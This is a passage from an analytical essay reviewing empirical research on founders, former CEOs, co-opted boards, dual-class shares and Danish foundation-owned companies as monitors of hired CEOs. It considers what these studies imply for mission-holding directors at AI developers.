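| Stock return on announcing an acquisition | 1.29 points higher | 0.23 points higher |
| Other directors with poor attendance | 2 points fewer | no difference |

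Founders do seem to differ on incentives, dismissal for poor returns and attendance. Li and Srinivasan conclude that founders' emotional ties and reputation matter in addition to expertise and money. But they go too far in describing all their results as unique to founders. Having a former CEO with a large stake on the board was associated with a cut in annual pay twice as large as the cut associated with a founder. Li and Srinivasan suggest that a CEO whose predecessor is on the board may simply have less bargaining power, which could also be true when the director is a founder. The difference between founders and former CEOs on acquisitions was not statistically significant.

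Companies in which a former CEO held a large stake forced out more CEOs, but not particularly those with bad returns. The former CEO could have been acting on a grudge, or judging the successor on something other than the share price. This evidence is weak because only about 4% of company-years had a former CEO with such a stake, so the regression probably contains around ten dismissals at these companies.

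Other research on former CEOs only partly supports the idea that founders are special. Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan (2011), in *Former CEO Directors*, found that companies with a former CEO on the board had better accounting performance, and that their decisions about dismissing the successor depended more on results. This conflicts with Li and Srinivasan's result for former CEOs, unless founders account for much of the effect. Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan also report that companies can rehire the former CEO after extremely poor performance, so founders are not the only directors who can step in when a board dismisses the CEO.

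A study of 358 CEO departures at large and mid-sized American companies from 1998 to 2001 suggests the opposite. The former CEO stayed on the board for at least two years in 130 of these cases, according to the researchers' article in Chief Executive, *When Is it Wise to Retain Former CEOs on the Board?*. IndustryWeek reported that companies that kept a non-founder CEO on the board tended to have lower stock returns afterwards. Those who stayed were often powerful, ageing CEOs with weaker records, so their companies might have done poorly anyway. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a former non-founder CEO is a useful director, and the case for treating founders separately rests mostly on Li and Srinivasan's comparison.

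Li and Srinivasan also tried more directly to separate the effect of having a founder on the board from the effect of the founder's shareholding. When they added the size of the founder's stake to the regressions, as a percentage of the company or in dollars, having a founder-director was still associated with stronger incentives, lower pay and more dismissals for poor returns. The stake mattered too, but less. This would be good evidence that founders do more than protect their investment, but the accepted manuscript is confusing on this point. In a footnote, Li and Srinivasan report a correlation of 0.93 between having a founder-director and the founder's percentage stake, and explain that they avoided using both together, although the main text describes regressions that include both. They may have meant the two measures of the stake. If the footnote is correct, the data can hardly distinguish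 the effect of a founder from that of the founder's shareholding. Either way, almost no one in the sample resembles a founder without shares.

### Why founders stay

Founders do not end up on boards at random, so the statistics could look much as they do now even if founders did nothing as directors. A founder who expects the company to do well has a reason to keep both the shares and the seat. Another may stay because the new CEO is unproven, in which case a high dismissal rate could reflect a risky appointment more than close monitoring. An executive who is confident of raising the share price may also be more willing to work under a founder and accept pay in stock.

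Li and Srinivasan addressed some of these possibilities. Their sample includes the internet boom and its collapse, when young technology companies had volatile share prices and many founders, but the results held when they compared companies only with others in the same industry and year. They also matched each founder-director firm with a company of the same age and similar market value that had no active founder. The results for incentives, annual pay, dismissal and attendance held, with estimates of similar size.

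The acquisition result held up less well in the matched comparison. The estimated advantage was 1.12 percentage points, close to the original, but the p-value was 0.18. If founders made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The comparison had only 522 observations, so it may have been too small to detect a real effect. Of the three decisions, acquisitions still have the weakest evidence that founders make a difference.

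A more serious limitation is that the regressions compare different companies rather than following the same company before and after its founder leaves the board. Matching on age and size can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how much the founder trusts the CEO. Economists often look for an instrument, something that affects whether a founder is on the board but has no other influence on the outcome. Li and Srinivasan say they had no good instrument and warn against drawing causal conclusions. They end by arguing that the evidence makes it more likely that founders raise a company's value, which is a slightly more causal reading than their warning allows.

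### Who chose the directors

Founders may also monitor well simply because they usually joined the board before the hired CEO and so are not co-opted. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested how much co-option matters at about 1,500 large, mid-sized and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47% of a board's directors were co-opted, meaning they had joined after the CEO took office.

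In Coles and colleagues' study, an increase in the co-opted share of the board of one standard deviation above the average (32 percentage points, or about three directors out of ten) reduced the sensitivity of CEO turnover to performance by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board, the link between stock returns and dismissal nearly disappeared. The study counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced, which is cruder than Li and Srinivasan's search of press reports and must include some CEOs who left willingly.

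The same increase in co-option was associated with annual pay that was about 7%, or $345,000, higher. Pay-for-performance sensitivity was about 12% lower, though this estimate was not quite statistically significant. Investment in buildings and equipment was 3% higher, but Coles and colleagues could not tell whether the extra investment was wasteful. They mention work by Pan and others, who found that investors' reactions to acquisitions worsened over a CEO's time in office, and that this partly tracked the CEO's growing control of the board.

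Companies with less co-opted boards were rather like founder-director firms in that they paid their CEOs less and dismissed them more often for poor returns. Directors' formal independence explained little of this. Independent directors who joined after the CEO behaved much like other co-opted directors, while those who joined before the CEO monitored more effectively. This helps explain why founder-director boards reacted more strongly to bad returns even though they had fewer independent directors than other boards.

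The evidence on co-option is also better suited to causal questions. Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between companies. They then used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required boards to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the sitting CEO. The reform was meant to strengthen boards, but it increased co-option for reasons unrelated to the CEO's performance. Other reforms came in at the same time, so the researchers had to separate their effects statistically, but the results were broadly the same.

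By a rough calculation, co-option could account for a third or more of the founder's apparent influence on pay. Coles and colleagues estimate that a fully co-opted board pays about 22% more than one with no co-opted directors. Suppose that a founder on a board of nine takes a seat that would otherwise have gone to somebody who joined under the CEO. The board then has one fewer co-opted director, which would lower pay by about 2.5%, roughly a third of the 7% gap that Li and Srinivasan found. If the founder's presence also keeps two old colleagues on the board, there are three fewer co-opted directors and the predicted cut is just over 7%, enough to account for the whole gap.

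Co-option probably explains less of the founder's effect on dismissals than on pay. The co-option estimates imply that a founder in one of nine board seats would increase turnover-performance sensitivity by about a fifth, but Li and Srinivasan found a much larger difference. The comparison is loose because the two studies measure dismissal differently. Li and Srinivasan controlled for the CEO's years in office, which rise with co-option, but not for co-option itself.

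For mission-holding directors, this may be the most encouraging statistical evidence in the literature on founders, because a director doesn't need to own shares to be independent of the CEO's patronage. But the measure would misclassify many of them, because it treats directors who join after the CEO as co-opted. That includes a director whom a trust appoints five years into the CEO's term, even if the CEO opposed the choice. A director's independence presumably depends on who selected them, and the date of arrival is only a convenient proxy.

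### Later studies of founders and hired CEOs

Jaskiewicz, Block and colleagues (2017) later complicated the pay results in *The Effects of Founder and Family Ownership on Hired CEOs’ Incentives* by distinguishing founders who own shares from families who do. They argue that families also care about goals such as the family's standing, and so offer a hired CEO more incentive pay, partly to reassure outsiders that the company is well run. Founders, in their view, focus on the company's performance and need such incentives less, and using too many can be counterproductive. Their analysis of 335 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, supported this theory.

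This seems to conflict with Li and Srinivasan's finding that founder-director firms tied the CEO's wealth more closely to the share price, but the two studies measure slightly different things. Jaskiewicz and colleagues studied owners, and a founder can own a large stake without sitting on the board. They also focused on the incentive pay that a company offers, whereas Li and Srinivasan included stock that the CEO had accumulated over the years. A CEO could receive modest new awards and still own enough stock that their wealth depends heavily on the share price. One of the results may also be wrong. Until someone applies both measures to the same companies, the claim that founders want strong incentives for hired CEOs is less secure than the claim that they dismiss them for poor returns.

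A companion study suggests that founders' preferences about pay extend below the CEO. Jaskiewicz, Block and colleagues (2017), in *Founder Versus Family Owners' Impact on Pay Dispersion Among Non-CEO Top Managers*, found that S&P 500 companies with founder owners had smaller differences in pay among the other top managers. Wider differences were associated with worse company performance. The smaller differences under founders seem more consistent with supervising executives closely than with making them compete for large rewards.

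Even where the incentives are strong, the CEO may be less free to respond to them. Neacsu (2015) found that stock options had a weaker effect on CEOs' willingness to take risks in companies dominated by founders or families, partly because such owners constrain what the CEO can do. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair*, likewise expected a CEO to have less room to make changes while the predecessor chairs the board. If so, comparing contracts will miss some of a founder's influence, because two CEOs with the same stock options may not be equally free to respond to them.

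Evidence from outside the United States is less direct. Mullins and Schoar (2015) surveyed CEOs in many countries and divided them into four types: founders, family members, professionals hired by family companies, and professionals at other companies. A CEO's type explained about as much of the variation in answers as the CEO's country did. Professional CEOs who work for a family therefore seem to have different beliefs and ways of managing. But a survey of CEOs' attitudes can't show whether boards pay these CEOs less or dismiss them sooner, and a family company may not have its founder on the board. Li and Srinivasan's estimates come from large American companies of two decades ago and may not hold in countries such as Germany or Japan.

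### The share price as the standard

All of this research is from the shareholders' point of view. Li and Srinivasan describe restrained pay, strong incentives and prompt dismissal as better governance because these should make shareholders richer. They did not study whether founder-directors made products safer, treated employees better or kept the company to its original purpose.

Some of a founder's apparent virtues could be drawbacks in a director who is supposed to protect safety. Suppose a CEO delays a product because of a safety concern, and the company's shares then trail its industry by 30 percentage points. Taken literally, Li and Srinivasan's estimate implies that her risk of dismissal would rise by 1.7 percentage points more with a founder on the board than without one. But a founder who understood the concern better than investors did might defend her instead. The estimate is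 an average over many companies, few of which can have faced such a choice, so it does not rule out either possibility.

Her contract would also matter while she was deciding. If the delay reduced the company's market value by $1 billion, she would lose about $2.2 million more at a typical founder-director firm than elsewhere. The share price doesn't reflect harm that only the public bears, so a board that wanted her to consider that harm would have reason to tie her wealth less closely to market value. Li and Srinivasan found that companies with a founder on the board tie the CEO's wealth to it more closely.

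## What happens to strategy when the founder or former CEO stays

Founders and other former CEOs can also influence a company by keeping it the way they left it. Researchers have looked at how much a new CEO changes the company's spending, businesses and senior staff while the previous CEO is still on the board, because pay contracts and share prices are poor evidence of this influence. Most of the former CEOs they studied were not founders, and many chaired the board, which gave them more power than an ordinary director.

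### Slower change under a former CEO

Quigley and Hambrick followed 181 successions between 1994 and 2006 at computer hardware, software and electronics companies, for up to five years each. The outgoing CEO was board chair immediately after the succession in 51% of cases and a year later in 39%. After five years, half of the new CEOs had left, and 21% of the rest still had their predecessor as chair.

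A chair sets the board's agenda, assigns directors to committees and has a large say in the CEO's pay, which is enough power to block a proposal openly. Harvey Golub, a former CEO of American Express whom Quigley and Hambrick quote, thought that a new CEO might also hold back changes to avoid hurting the predecessor's feelings.

Quigley and Hambrick measured the reallocation of spending using advertising, research, and selling and administrative costs, each as a share of sales. They added up how far these shares had moved in either direction since the year before the succession. They also counted acquisitions, divestitures (sales of parts of the business), and senior executives who joined or left. They measured change in performance by how far the company's results had moved relative to its industry's, again in either direction. If a company trailed its industry by four points before the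 succession, it has moved three points whether it now trails by one or by seven.

| Outcome | While the predecessor was chair | First year after the predecessor left the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Reallocation of spending | about 24% less | about 16% more |
| Divestitures | fewer | more |
| Acquisitions | no detectable difference | fewer |
| Senior executives leaving | fewer | more |
| Senior executives joining | no detectable difference | more |
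| Movement in return on assets | about 29% smaller | about 21% larger |
| Movement in shareholder returns | about 29% smaller | no detectable difference |

The percentages are what the regression coefficients imply after controlling for the company's size, earlier performance and other characteristics.

New CEOs whose predecessors stayed on as board chair seem to have been freer to add to the company than to remove anything from it. They bought businesses and hired executives at about the usual rate, but sold fewer businesses and lost fewer executives. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that predecessors mind the start of a new project less than the end of an old one.

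They also interpret the burst of activity after the predecessor leaves as changes the new CEO had wanted to make earlier. This is plausible but less certain than it looks. The published averages imply roughly 138 "first years" without the predecessor, but only about 92 predecessors stayed on as chair. Many of these years must therefore come from companies where the predecessor left the chair immediately, so the first year without them was also the new CEO's first year in the job. The regressions control for the CEO's year in office, which reduces this problem.

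The link from strategy to performance is also weak. Controlling for the measured strategic changes barely reduced the former CEO's effect on performance, moving the coefficient only from −0.34 to −0.33. If former CEOs kept results steady by preventing those changes, controlling for them should have removed much of the effect. Most of it must work through something that Quigley and Hambrick didn't measure, such as pricing or product design, or else reflect the kind of company that keeps its former CEO as chair.

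Quigley and Hambrick also found that a predecessor staying as chair was associated with gains in return on assets about 32% smaller and losses about 12% smaller. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, and shareholder returns showed a similar pattern. A former CEO may therefore hold back a successor's good ideas more than the bad ones, although the difference between the two estimates is only about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. Quigley and Hambrick had not predicted the pattern and warn that it might not appear in more stable industries, where a new CEO with a free hand could do more damage.

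### Founder status as an instrument

A board that is happy with the company's direction may keep the old CEO as chair and also choose a cautious successor. Companies that kept the old CEO would then tend to have more cautious successors, even if the chair had no influence. Boards kept the old CEO more often when shareholder returns had been high. Among companies with returns in the top third before the succession, 28 kept the old CEO as chair for at least a year and 26 parted with the old CEO completely. In the bottom third, 15 kept the old CEO and 37 did not.

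Quigley and Hambrick dealt with this partly by controlling for signs of what the board wanted, such as whether it had forced out the old CEO or hired the new one from outside. They also applied a two-stage statistical correction. The first stage predicts which predecessors will stay as chair, based on whether they founded the company, whether they were over 65, and how many directors were independent. The second stage uses that prediction to adjust the estimated effect of staying.

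Founder status serves here as an instrument, so the method works best if founder status affects the amount of change only through who stays as chair. This assumption is risky because a founder who has left the board may still own a large block of shares, have loyal friends among the executives and have designed the products that the new CEO would like to drop. The corrected estimate could therefore include some of the founder's other influence, or understate the effect of staying as chair. Quigley and Hambrick point out that founder status had only a small correlation with each kind of change, but this can't rule out a direct influence, because two opposite effects could cancel out.

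Because of its method, the study also has no separate estimate of founders' effect. Quigley and Hambrick checked whether predecessors who stayed on as chair had a larger effect if they had founded the company, owned more shares, served longer as CEO or achieved better results. None of these made a significant difference, and they conclude that being chair was enough to produce the effect. Founders accounted for only about a quarter of the observations, so the check could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it doesn't support the idea that founders are unusually good at preserving a strategy.

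### Product testing at EMC

A dispute at the data storage company EMC shows how a former CEO can slow a change without preventing it. Michael Ruettgers, who was not EMC's founder, handed the CEO's job to Joseph Tucci in 2001 and stayed as chair. Jason Schloetzer, who researches CEO succession, writes in a Chief Executive article that Ruettgers kept attending weekly operations meetings and required Tucci to consult him on key decisions.

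EMC put new products through 28 days of quality checks. Tucci wanted to shorten the process to save money, but Ruettgers strongly supported the existing process and told him to prove that a shorter one would work. Tucci won approval after six months, and the new process halved the cost of testing. Ruettgers meanwhile told a reporter that he would give Tucci an A for innovation and an F for financial management and the stock price. Amid rumours that Tucci might lose his job, the board intervened to support him, though Ruettgers remained chair until January 2006.

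Ruettgers met three of the four conditions for changing a decision. He disagreed with Tucci, the CEO, learned of the plan early because he attended the operating meetings, and had enough power as chair to delay it. But he could not keep delaying it once Tucci had evidence and the other directors' support.

People who want a mission-holding director at an AI developer often hope that this person will also insist on proof before the company cuts back its tests. At EMC, the demand for proof may have improved the new process or wasted six months. Schloetzer reports the savings but not whether more faulty products reached customers, so we can't tell which of the two men was right about the tests.

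### Stock returns after the former CEO stays

In a 2010 study of 358 CEO departures, Evans, Nagarajan and Schloetzer found lower stock returns in the two years after the change of CEO at companies that kept a non-founder CEO on the board. They found no significant association between a founder staying on the board and later returns.

This suggests that founders do less harm than other former CEOs, but it isn't evidence that they help. A nonsignificant result can also mean the sample had too few founders to detect a modest effect. Schloetzer and his colleagues suspect that other former CEOs lack a founder's financial and personal attachment to the company.

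The choice of successor also complicates the comparison. Companies that kept the old CEO on the board were more likely to appoint a younger insider who had never been a CEO and who sometimes had family ties to the predecessor. Slow change or poor returns might then be due to the inexperience of the successor, whose selection the former CEO would have influenced.

Nguyen and Lee (2023), in *How do predecessor CEOs on boards affect succession performance?*, describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. The telephone company Qwest nevertheless required its CEOs to leave the board when they left the job. Jeffrey Bewkes, who became CEO of Time Warner, reportedly had a contract that let him resign if his predecessor stayed on the board for more than a year.

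### Help from other directors

The EMC board's intervention suggests that other directors can limit a former CEO's influence. Cummings, Eggers and Wang (2021) studied this possibility in *Monitoring the monitor*, particularly for new CEOs from outside the company. An outsider is less likely to share the former CEO's view of the business and has fewer allies there.

When a CEO hired from outside worked under a predecessor who chaired the board, companies with more independent directors changed strategy more. *Above Board* (Simpson and Cummings, 2022) reports that when board independence was one standard deviation higher, equivalent to having seven independent directors instead of six on a board of nine, reallocation of spending was higher by about half a standard deviation and divestiture by about a third. In the paper's example, if companies typically reallocate $1 million, and most fall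 within $200,000 of that, one more independent director goes with about $1.1 million. There was no clear effect on acquisitions, which varied widely between companies.

Independent directors may have helped the new CEO overrule the chair. But candidates who want to change a company may also turn down jobs from boards full of the old CEO's associates, so boards with more independent directors may simply hire more CEOs who want change. The study measured how much companies changed, not whether the changes were wise.

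It also raises a problem for Quigley and Hambrick, who use the share of independent directors as another instrument to correct for who stays as chair. If independent directors themselves help a new CEO sell businesses and move money, that share affects strategy directly, and the correction is less reliable.

Independent directors can help or hinder a founder who wants to protect the company's purpose. Monitoring theory suggests that they may support the founder against a careless CEO. In the cases that Cummings and colleagues studied, however, they seem to have supported the change the new CEO wanted.

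### The risk of early dismissal

A new CEO may also leave the old strategy alone to keep the job. In *When CEOs step down but remain as board chair, what's the forecast*, Kwok and Davis (2021) summarise an Academy of Management Journal study of successions at S&P 500 companies from 2001 to 2012. New CEOs in the study were 2.42 times as likely to be dismissed early if their predecessor stayed as chair, and 1.53 times as likely if the stock market reacted negatively to their appointment. How much these ratios matter in practice depends on how common early dismissal is. If 5% of new CEOs would otherwise lose the job early, for instance, a predecessor who stayed as chair would raise the figure to about 12%.

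Science Daily's *New CEOs can raise their social game to keep their jobs* (2019) reports that new CEOs in the study could improve their chances with the former CEO by promising continuity, but this made a bad market reaction more dangerous for them. Promoting themselves softened the damage from a bad reaction but could alienate the former CEO. Both approaches are therefore risky for a new CEO who has already disappointed investors and whose predecessor chairs the board.

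Kwok and Davis give Disney as an example. Bob Chapek became CEO in 2020 while his predecessor, Bob Iger, stayed as executive chairman and kept much of the real control. Chapek lost the job in less than three years, and Iger returned as CEO. Disney's shares had also fallen by more than 40% in Chapek's last year, so both of the study's risk factors were present and their effects can't be separated in this case.

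These findings are partly in tension with Li and Srinivasan's, which link founder-directors to more dismissals mainly after poor stock returns. The studies cover different people, since most of the former CEOs in the S&P 500 study were presumably not founders, and the risk of dismissal may differ between a CEO's first years and later ones. Early dismissals may also have biased Quigley and Hambrick's results, because the two researchers excluded new CEOs who lasted less than 12 months. If the boldest successors were dismissed first, the sample contains too many cautious ones, which would make the average successor under a former CEO look less inclined to change strategy.

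### Whether votes protect a founder's job

A founder who is still CEO may use shares with extra votes to avoid being replaced, and many critics of dual-class shares assume that this works. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, tested this assumption on venture-backed American companies that went public between 2002 and 2020. They compared 79 companies whose insiders held shares with extra votes to 158 similar companies that had one class of shares. Founders were CEOs at 89% of the dual-class companies and 42% of the others.

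Half of the dual-class CEOs had left within 5.6 years of the stock market listing, compared with 4.4 years for the other CEOs. Nearly all of the difference arose because dual-class companies were sold less often, so it is weak evidence that dual-class shares protect CEOs from dismissal. A sale counts as the end of a CEO's tenure because the CEO no longer runs an independent public company. By July 2025, a sale or delisting had ended the CEO's tenure at 16% of dual-class companies and 32% of the others.

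Other departures, such as resignations and dismissals, had occurred at 38% of dual-class companies and 39% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant after allowing for company sales. Dual-class CEOs whose companies had stock returns in the bottom fifth were about four times as likely to leave in the following year as those in the top fifth.

Aran and colleagues estimate that poor performance caused 66% of CEO departures at dual-class companies and 59% at the others. The difference has a very wide margin of error, from 46 points lower to 56 points higher at dual-class companies. The study shows that founders with extra votes can lose their jobs for poor results, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out that those votes make a difference.

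Extra votes also don't give the CEO full control at most of these companies. The average dual-class CEO had 25.6% of the votes just after the listing, and only 11 of the 79 had a majority. Venture capital investors together averaged 37%. At Lyft, one of the two founders, Logan Green, handed the CEO's job to an outside executive and became chair four years after the company listed in 2019. The founders had about 48% of the votes between them at the listing, and critics had predicted that they would control the company indefinitely.

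Many founders stay at the company after they are replaced as CEO. Aran and colleagues traced 31 dual-class CEOs who left because of illness or for reasons other than a sale. Of these, 21 kept a role at the company, 16 of them as chair, and 4 of the 31 later returned as CEO. On average, they had 36% of the votes when they stepped down. Extra votes may therefore do little to keep founders in the CEO job but much to keep them on the board, where the new CEO will have to deal with them.

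The lower rate of acquisitions could also matter to a company's mission, because a buyer may not share it. A founder has reason to resist a sale that would end both their job and their extra votes. But the comparison doesn't establish that the votes prevented any sales. Founders who hope to sell may not ask for shares with extra votes, and Aran and colleagues could match companies only on observable characteristics.

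### Which course the founder preserves

If former CEOs do slow change, the effect on a mission depends on what the company was doing before. Suppose the founder of an AI developer introduced long outside testing before each release, then stayed as chair under a commercial CEO. Like Ruettgers, the founder might defend the tests and make the CEO prove that shorter ones were safe. But if the founder had built the company on fast releases, the same attachment to old decisions could make it harder for a new CEO to introduce those tests.

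Founders also sometimes defend an idea of the company that it has recently abandoned in practice. In February 2007, Howard Schultz, then chair of Starbucks, bypassed the CEO, Jim Donald, and sent a memo to senior executives. According to Schloetzer, who counts Schultz as a founder, the memo warned that automatic espresso machines, the current store designs and other things were eroding the brand. Schultz became CEO again the following year. He was trying to restore an earlier course, which meant changing the current one. Studies that measure only the amount of change would count such a founder as promoting change, even though the aim was to preserve something.

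Even a founder whose old strategy served the mission may protect only part of it. In Quigley and Hambrick's study, new CEOs kept buying businesses and hiring executives while their predecessors chaired the board. At an AI developer, a founder could save the safety team from cuts while the company added products faster than the team could test them. The founder's protection may also end when the founder leaves, whereas a trust with a permanent right to appoint directors could continue it.

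A trust's appointee usually has no past decisions at the company to defend, so former CEOs' reasons for resisting change may not apply. Some chairs in Quigley and Hambrick's sample had never been the company's CEO. Their companies reallocated spending about as much as companies where the new CEO was also chair, and replaced more of their senior executives. Few of these chairs are likely to have represented a charity or trust, so the finding shows only that a chair who has never been the company's CEO need not hold a new CEO back.

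## Studies of directors appointed by foundations and by employees

Directors appointed by foundations usually don't own a founder's shares or have their own past decisions as CEO to defend. Denmark has enough foundation-controlled companies for researchers to compare them statistically with other companies. Employee representatives on boards also don't answer to investors, and changes in German and Finnish law have made it easier to isolate their effects.

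### How a Danish foundation controls a company

An industrial foundation is usually created when a company's founder, late in their career, donates a controlling block of shares to it. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The founder writes the foundation's charter and picks its first board, and after that the board generally elects its own new members (Hansmann and Thomsen, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, 2018). Some charters reserve a seat for a descendant of the founder or let an outside body appoint directors. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882.

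The company has its own board, which appoints the CEO. The foundation elects that board and can replace its members, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. If the company has dual-class shares, the foundation can do this while owning less than half of the capital.

A foundation's mission often overlaps with the success of the company it owns. Under its charter, the Hempel Foundation's first purpose is to continue and develop the paint maker it owns. It supports culture, science and other good causes only to the extent that it has fulfilled that purpose. Directors who follow such a charter will often want the same things as a long-term shareholder.

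Almost nobody outside the foundation can discipline its directors. A government regulator checks that they obey the law and the charter, but it can't intervene in business decisions, and it can remove directors only for gross violations, which do not include poor profits. Private parties generally have no right to sue over mismanagement. The directors also have little money at stake. They receive a fixed fee, which averaged about $13,600 a year in Hansmann and Thomsen's data, compared with $42,200 for directors of listed companies without a foundation owner. About a tenth are unpaid. Their average age is 64, so few probably hope the seat will lead to a better job.

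The rules for such foundations vary by country in most of Europe. Philea (2026), an association of European foundations, describes a model law that would require at least three directors, so that they can watch one another, and would state that a foundation's board must oversee the company as well as the foundation. In the United States, a 1969 tax law bars most private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares, which is one reason the evidence is mainly Danish.

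### Turnover, borrowing and survival

Foundation-owned companies in Denmark have not done worse than others, although Fama and Jensen's theory suggests they should, because directors with no financial stake will monitor managers weakly. From 1995 to 2002 their return on equity averaged 14.5%, compared with 12.4% at family-owned companies and 9.1% at companies with dispersed shareholders, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Most studies likewise find no significant difference in performance (Block 2020). The Danish comparison may overstate the relative performance of foundation-owned companies, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other companies, which then drop out of the data. Smaller foundation-owned companies also tend to be less profitable than their peers, while larger ones tend to be more profitable.

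In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) used the Danish register of industrial foundations to identify 394 non-financial foundation-owned companies and studied their behavior from 2003 to 2012. They compared these companies with roughly 50,000 others a year, then separately with large companies and with family-owned ones, controlling for size, industry and profitability.

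| Outcome at foundation-owned companies | Compared with all others | Compared with large companies | Compared with family-owned companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top managers leaving each year, per 100 profitable companies | 7.0 fewer | 7.7 fewer | 2.7 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Additional departures after a loss, per 100 companies | 8.6 more | no significant difference | 10.1 more |
| Equity as a share of assets | 10.7 points higher | 8.0 points higher | 6.4 points higher |
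| Odds that the company closes or disappears in a merger | 36% lower | 58% lower | no significant difference |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |

The first two rows need to be read together, because foundation-owned companies kept their managers longer in good times but had a larger rise in departures after a loss. That rise was about 11 per 100 companies at foundation-owned firms, 3 per 100 at all other firms and 1 per 100 at family firms. Combined, the estimates imply that managers left loss-making foundation-owned companies about as often as they left other loss-making companies, and more often than they left loss-making family companies. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that family owners find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives. The stronger response to losses at foundation-owned companies resembles what Li and Srinivasan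 found for founder-directors, although the directors of foundation-owned companies have no fortune at stake.

The turnover result has two weaknesses. Thomsen and colleagues couldn't tell whether a manager resigned or was dismissed. Also, before adjustment, foundation-owned companies had more departures, with 13 a year per 100 companies compared with 7 per 100 at other companies. The regression reverses this difference because it adjusts for the larger number of top managers at foundation-owned companies. The adjustment assumes a straight-line relationship, and if it overcorrects, the apparent loyalty to managers in good times may be exaggerated.

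Lower borrowing is the firmer finding, because it appears in the raw data and in all three comparisons. A foundation that must preserve its endowment has good reason to avoid debt, and it may be unwilling to sell shares and dilute its control. Lower borrowing makes a company more likely to survive a bad year, but it can also mean passing up investments the company can't fund from its own profits.

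Foundation-owned companies scored only 0.003 to 0.004 higher on the part of the long-term behaviour index that concerns employees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their higher overall scores came mainly from financing.

About 30% of foundation-owned companies survived beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. Much of this gap may reflect which companies founders donate rather than how foundations govern them. Founders usually donate companies that have already lasted for decades, and few set up a foundation to preserve a failing one.

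These studies don't show what foundations pay a CEO, because Hansmann and Thomsen's pay data cover directors, and Thomsen and colleagues did not examine pay as an outcome. At the 14 listed companies that foundations controlled, the company's own directors earned about $76,000 on average. Directors at the 14 largest other listed companies earned almost exactly the same, though the foundation-owned companies were about twice as large. This may reflect restraint in directors' pay, but it is weak evidence of restraint in executive pay.

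Schröder and Thomsen's more recent *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025) tests the model outside Denmark. It compares 97 listed companies from around the world, in which a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes, with 199 companies matched by industry and size, using data from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had higher accounting profits and a higher Tobin's Q, and investors reacted better to their acquisitions. The acquisition result does not fit the view that managers without a demanding owner will waste money on expansion. Schröder and Thomsen also mention evidence that foundation-owned companies protected employment better in a crisis, an effect the Danish index did not show in ordinary years.

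Schröder and Thomsen are cautious about attributing companies' performance to foundation ownership. Founders decide whether to create a foundation, and they may do so when the company already has an unusual culture or purpose. Foundation ownership also changes so rarely that researchers can seldom observe the same company with and without it. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive with other forms of ownership, which seems right.

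### Distance between the foundation and the company

In some foundations, the same people sit on the boards of both the foundation and its company, and the foundation has no staff or office. Others have their own directors, their own premises and several companies to compare. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, call this separation managerial distance. They argue that more distant directors will judge the company more objectively, much as an outside owner would.

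The 2018 version of the study, which covers 110 Danish companies over about five years, turns the idea into an index. A company gets one point for each of the following:

- no more than two people sit on both boards;
- private investors own a minority of the company;
- the company's minority shares trade on the stock exchange;
- the foundation owns more than one company;
- the foundation and the company have different addresses;
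- the charter gives the foundation a general charitable purpose.

A company's outside shares can't be both privately held and listed, so the highest possible score is 5. The average was 2.1.

| Score | Average return on assets | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 37% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 5% |

The averages rise steeply, but only about 14 companies' worth of observations have a score of 4 or 5, and high scorers tend to be larger. After controlling for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen estimate that each extra point goes with a 1.1 percentage point higher return on assets, which is still considerable when the average return is 5%. They could not show that any one of the six features was responsible. When they entered all six separately, only private minority ownership stood out, and only weakly.

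The index gives the same point to every company with two or fewer shared directors, but returns differed within that group. Companies did best, with an average return of 9.4%, when at least one company director or executive sat on the foundation's board but such members made up no more than a quarter of it, which means one person on a typical board of six. Companies with no overlap averaged 3.5%, slightly less than the 4.0% at companies with complete overlap. Hansmann and Thomsen attribute this pattern to one or two shared members keeping an independent board informed, which fits the theory that a board without information has little real authority. However, only about eight companies had no shared members, so a few weak businesses could explain their low average.

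Greater distance also seems to make a change of CEO more likely. About 6.5% of these companies changed their CEO each year, which is low by international standards. Each extra point on the index multiplied the odds of a change by about 1.6. The effect was larger when profits were poor, although the evidence for this is weaker. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a fall of ten percentage points in return on assets nearly triples the odds of a new CEO at a company with a score of 3 but makes little difference at a company with a score of 0. The data again do not separate dismissals from retirements, and at the average rate of turnover the regression would contain only about 22 changes of CEO.

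Denmark's foundation-owned banks fared worse. From 1988, savings associations could become listed companies controlled by a foundation, and the law at first required more than half of the foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Seventeen converted, and only six survived to 2009. Some failed after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. Parliament dropped the overlap rule in 2011. The banks' record supports keeping more distance between a foundation's board and the company's, but a financial crisis is hard on any bank. These foundations also had no successful founder whose company the directors might feel bound to preserve.

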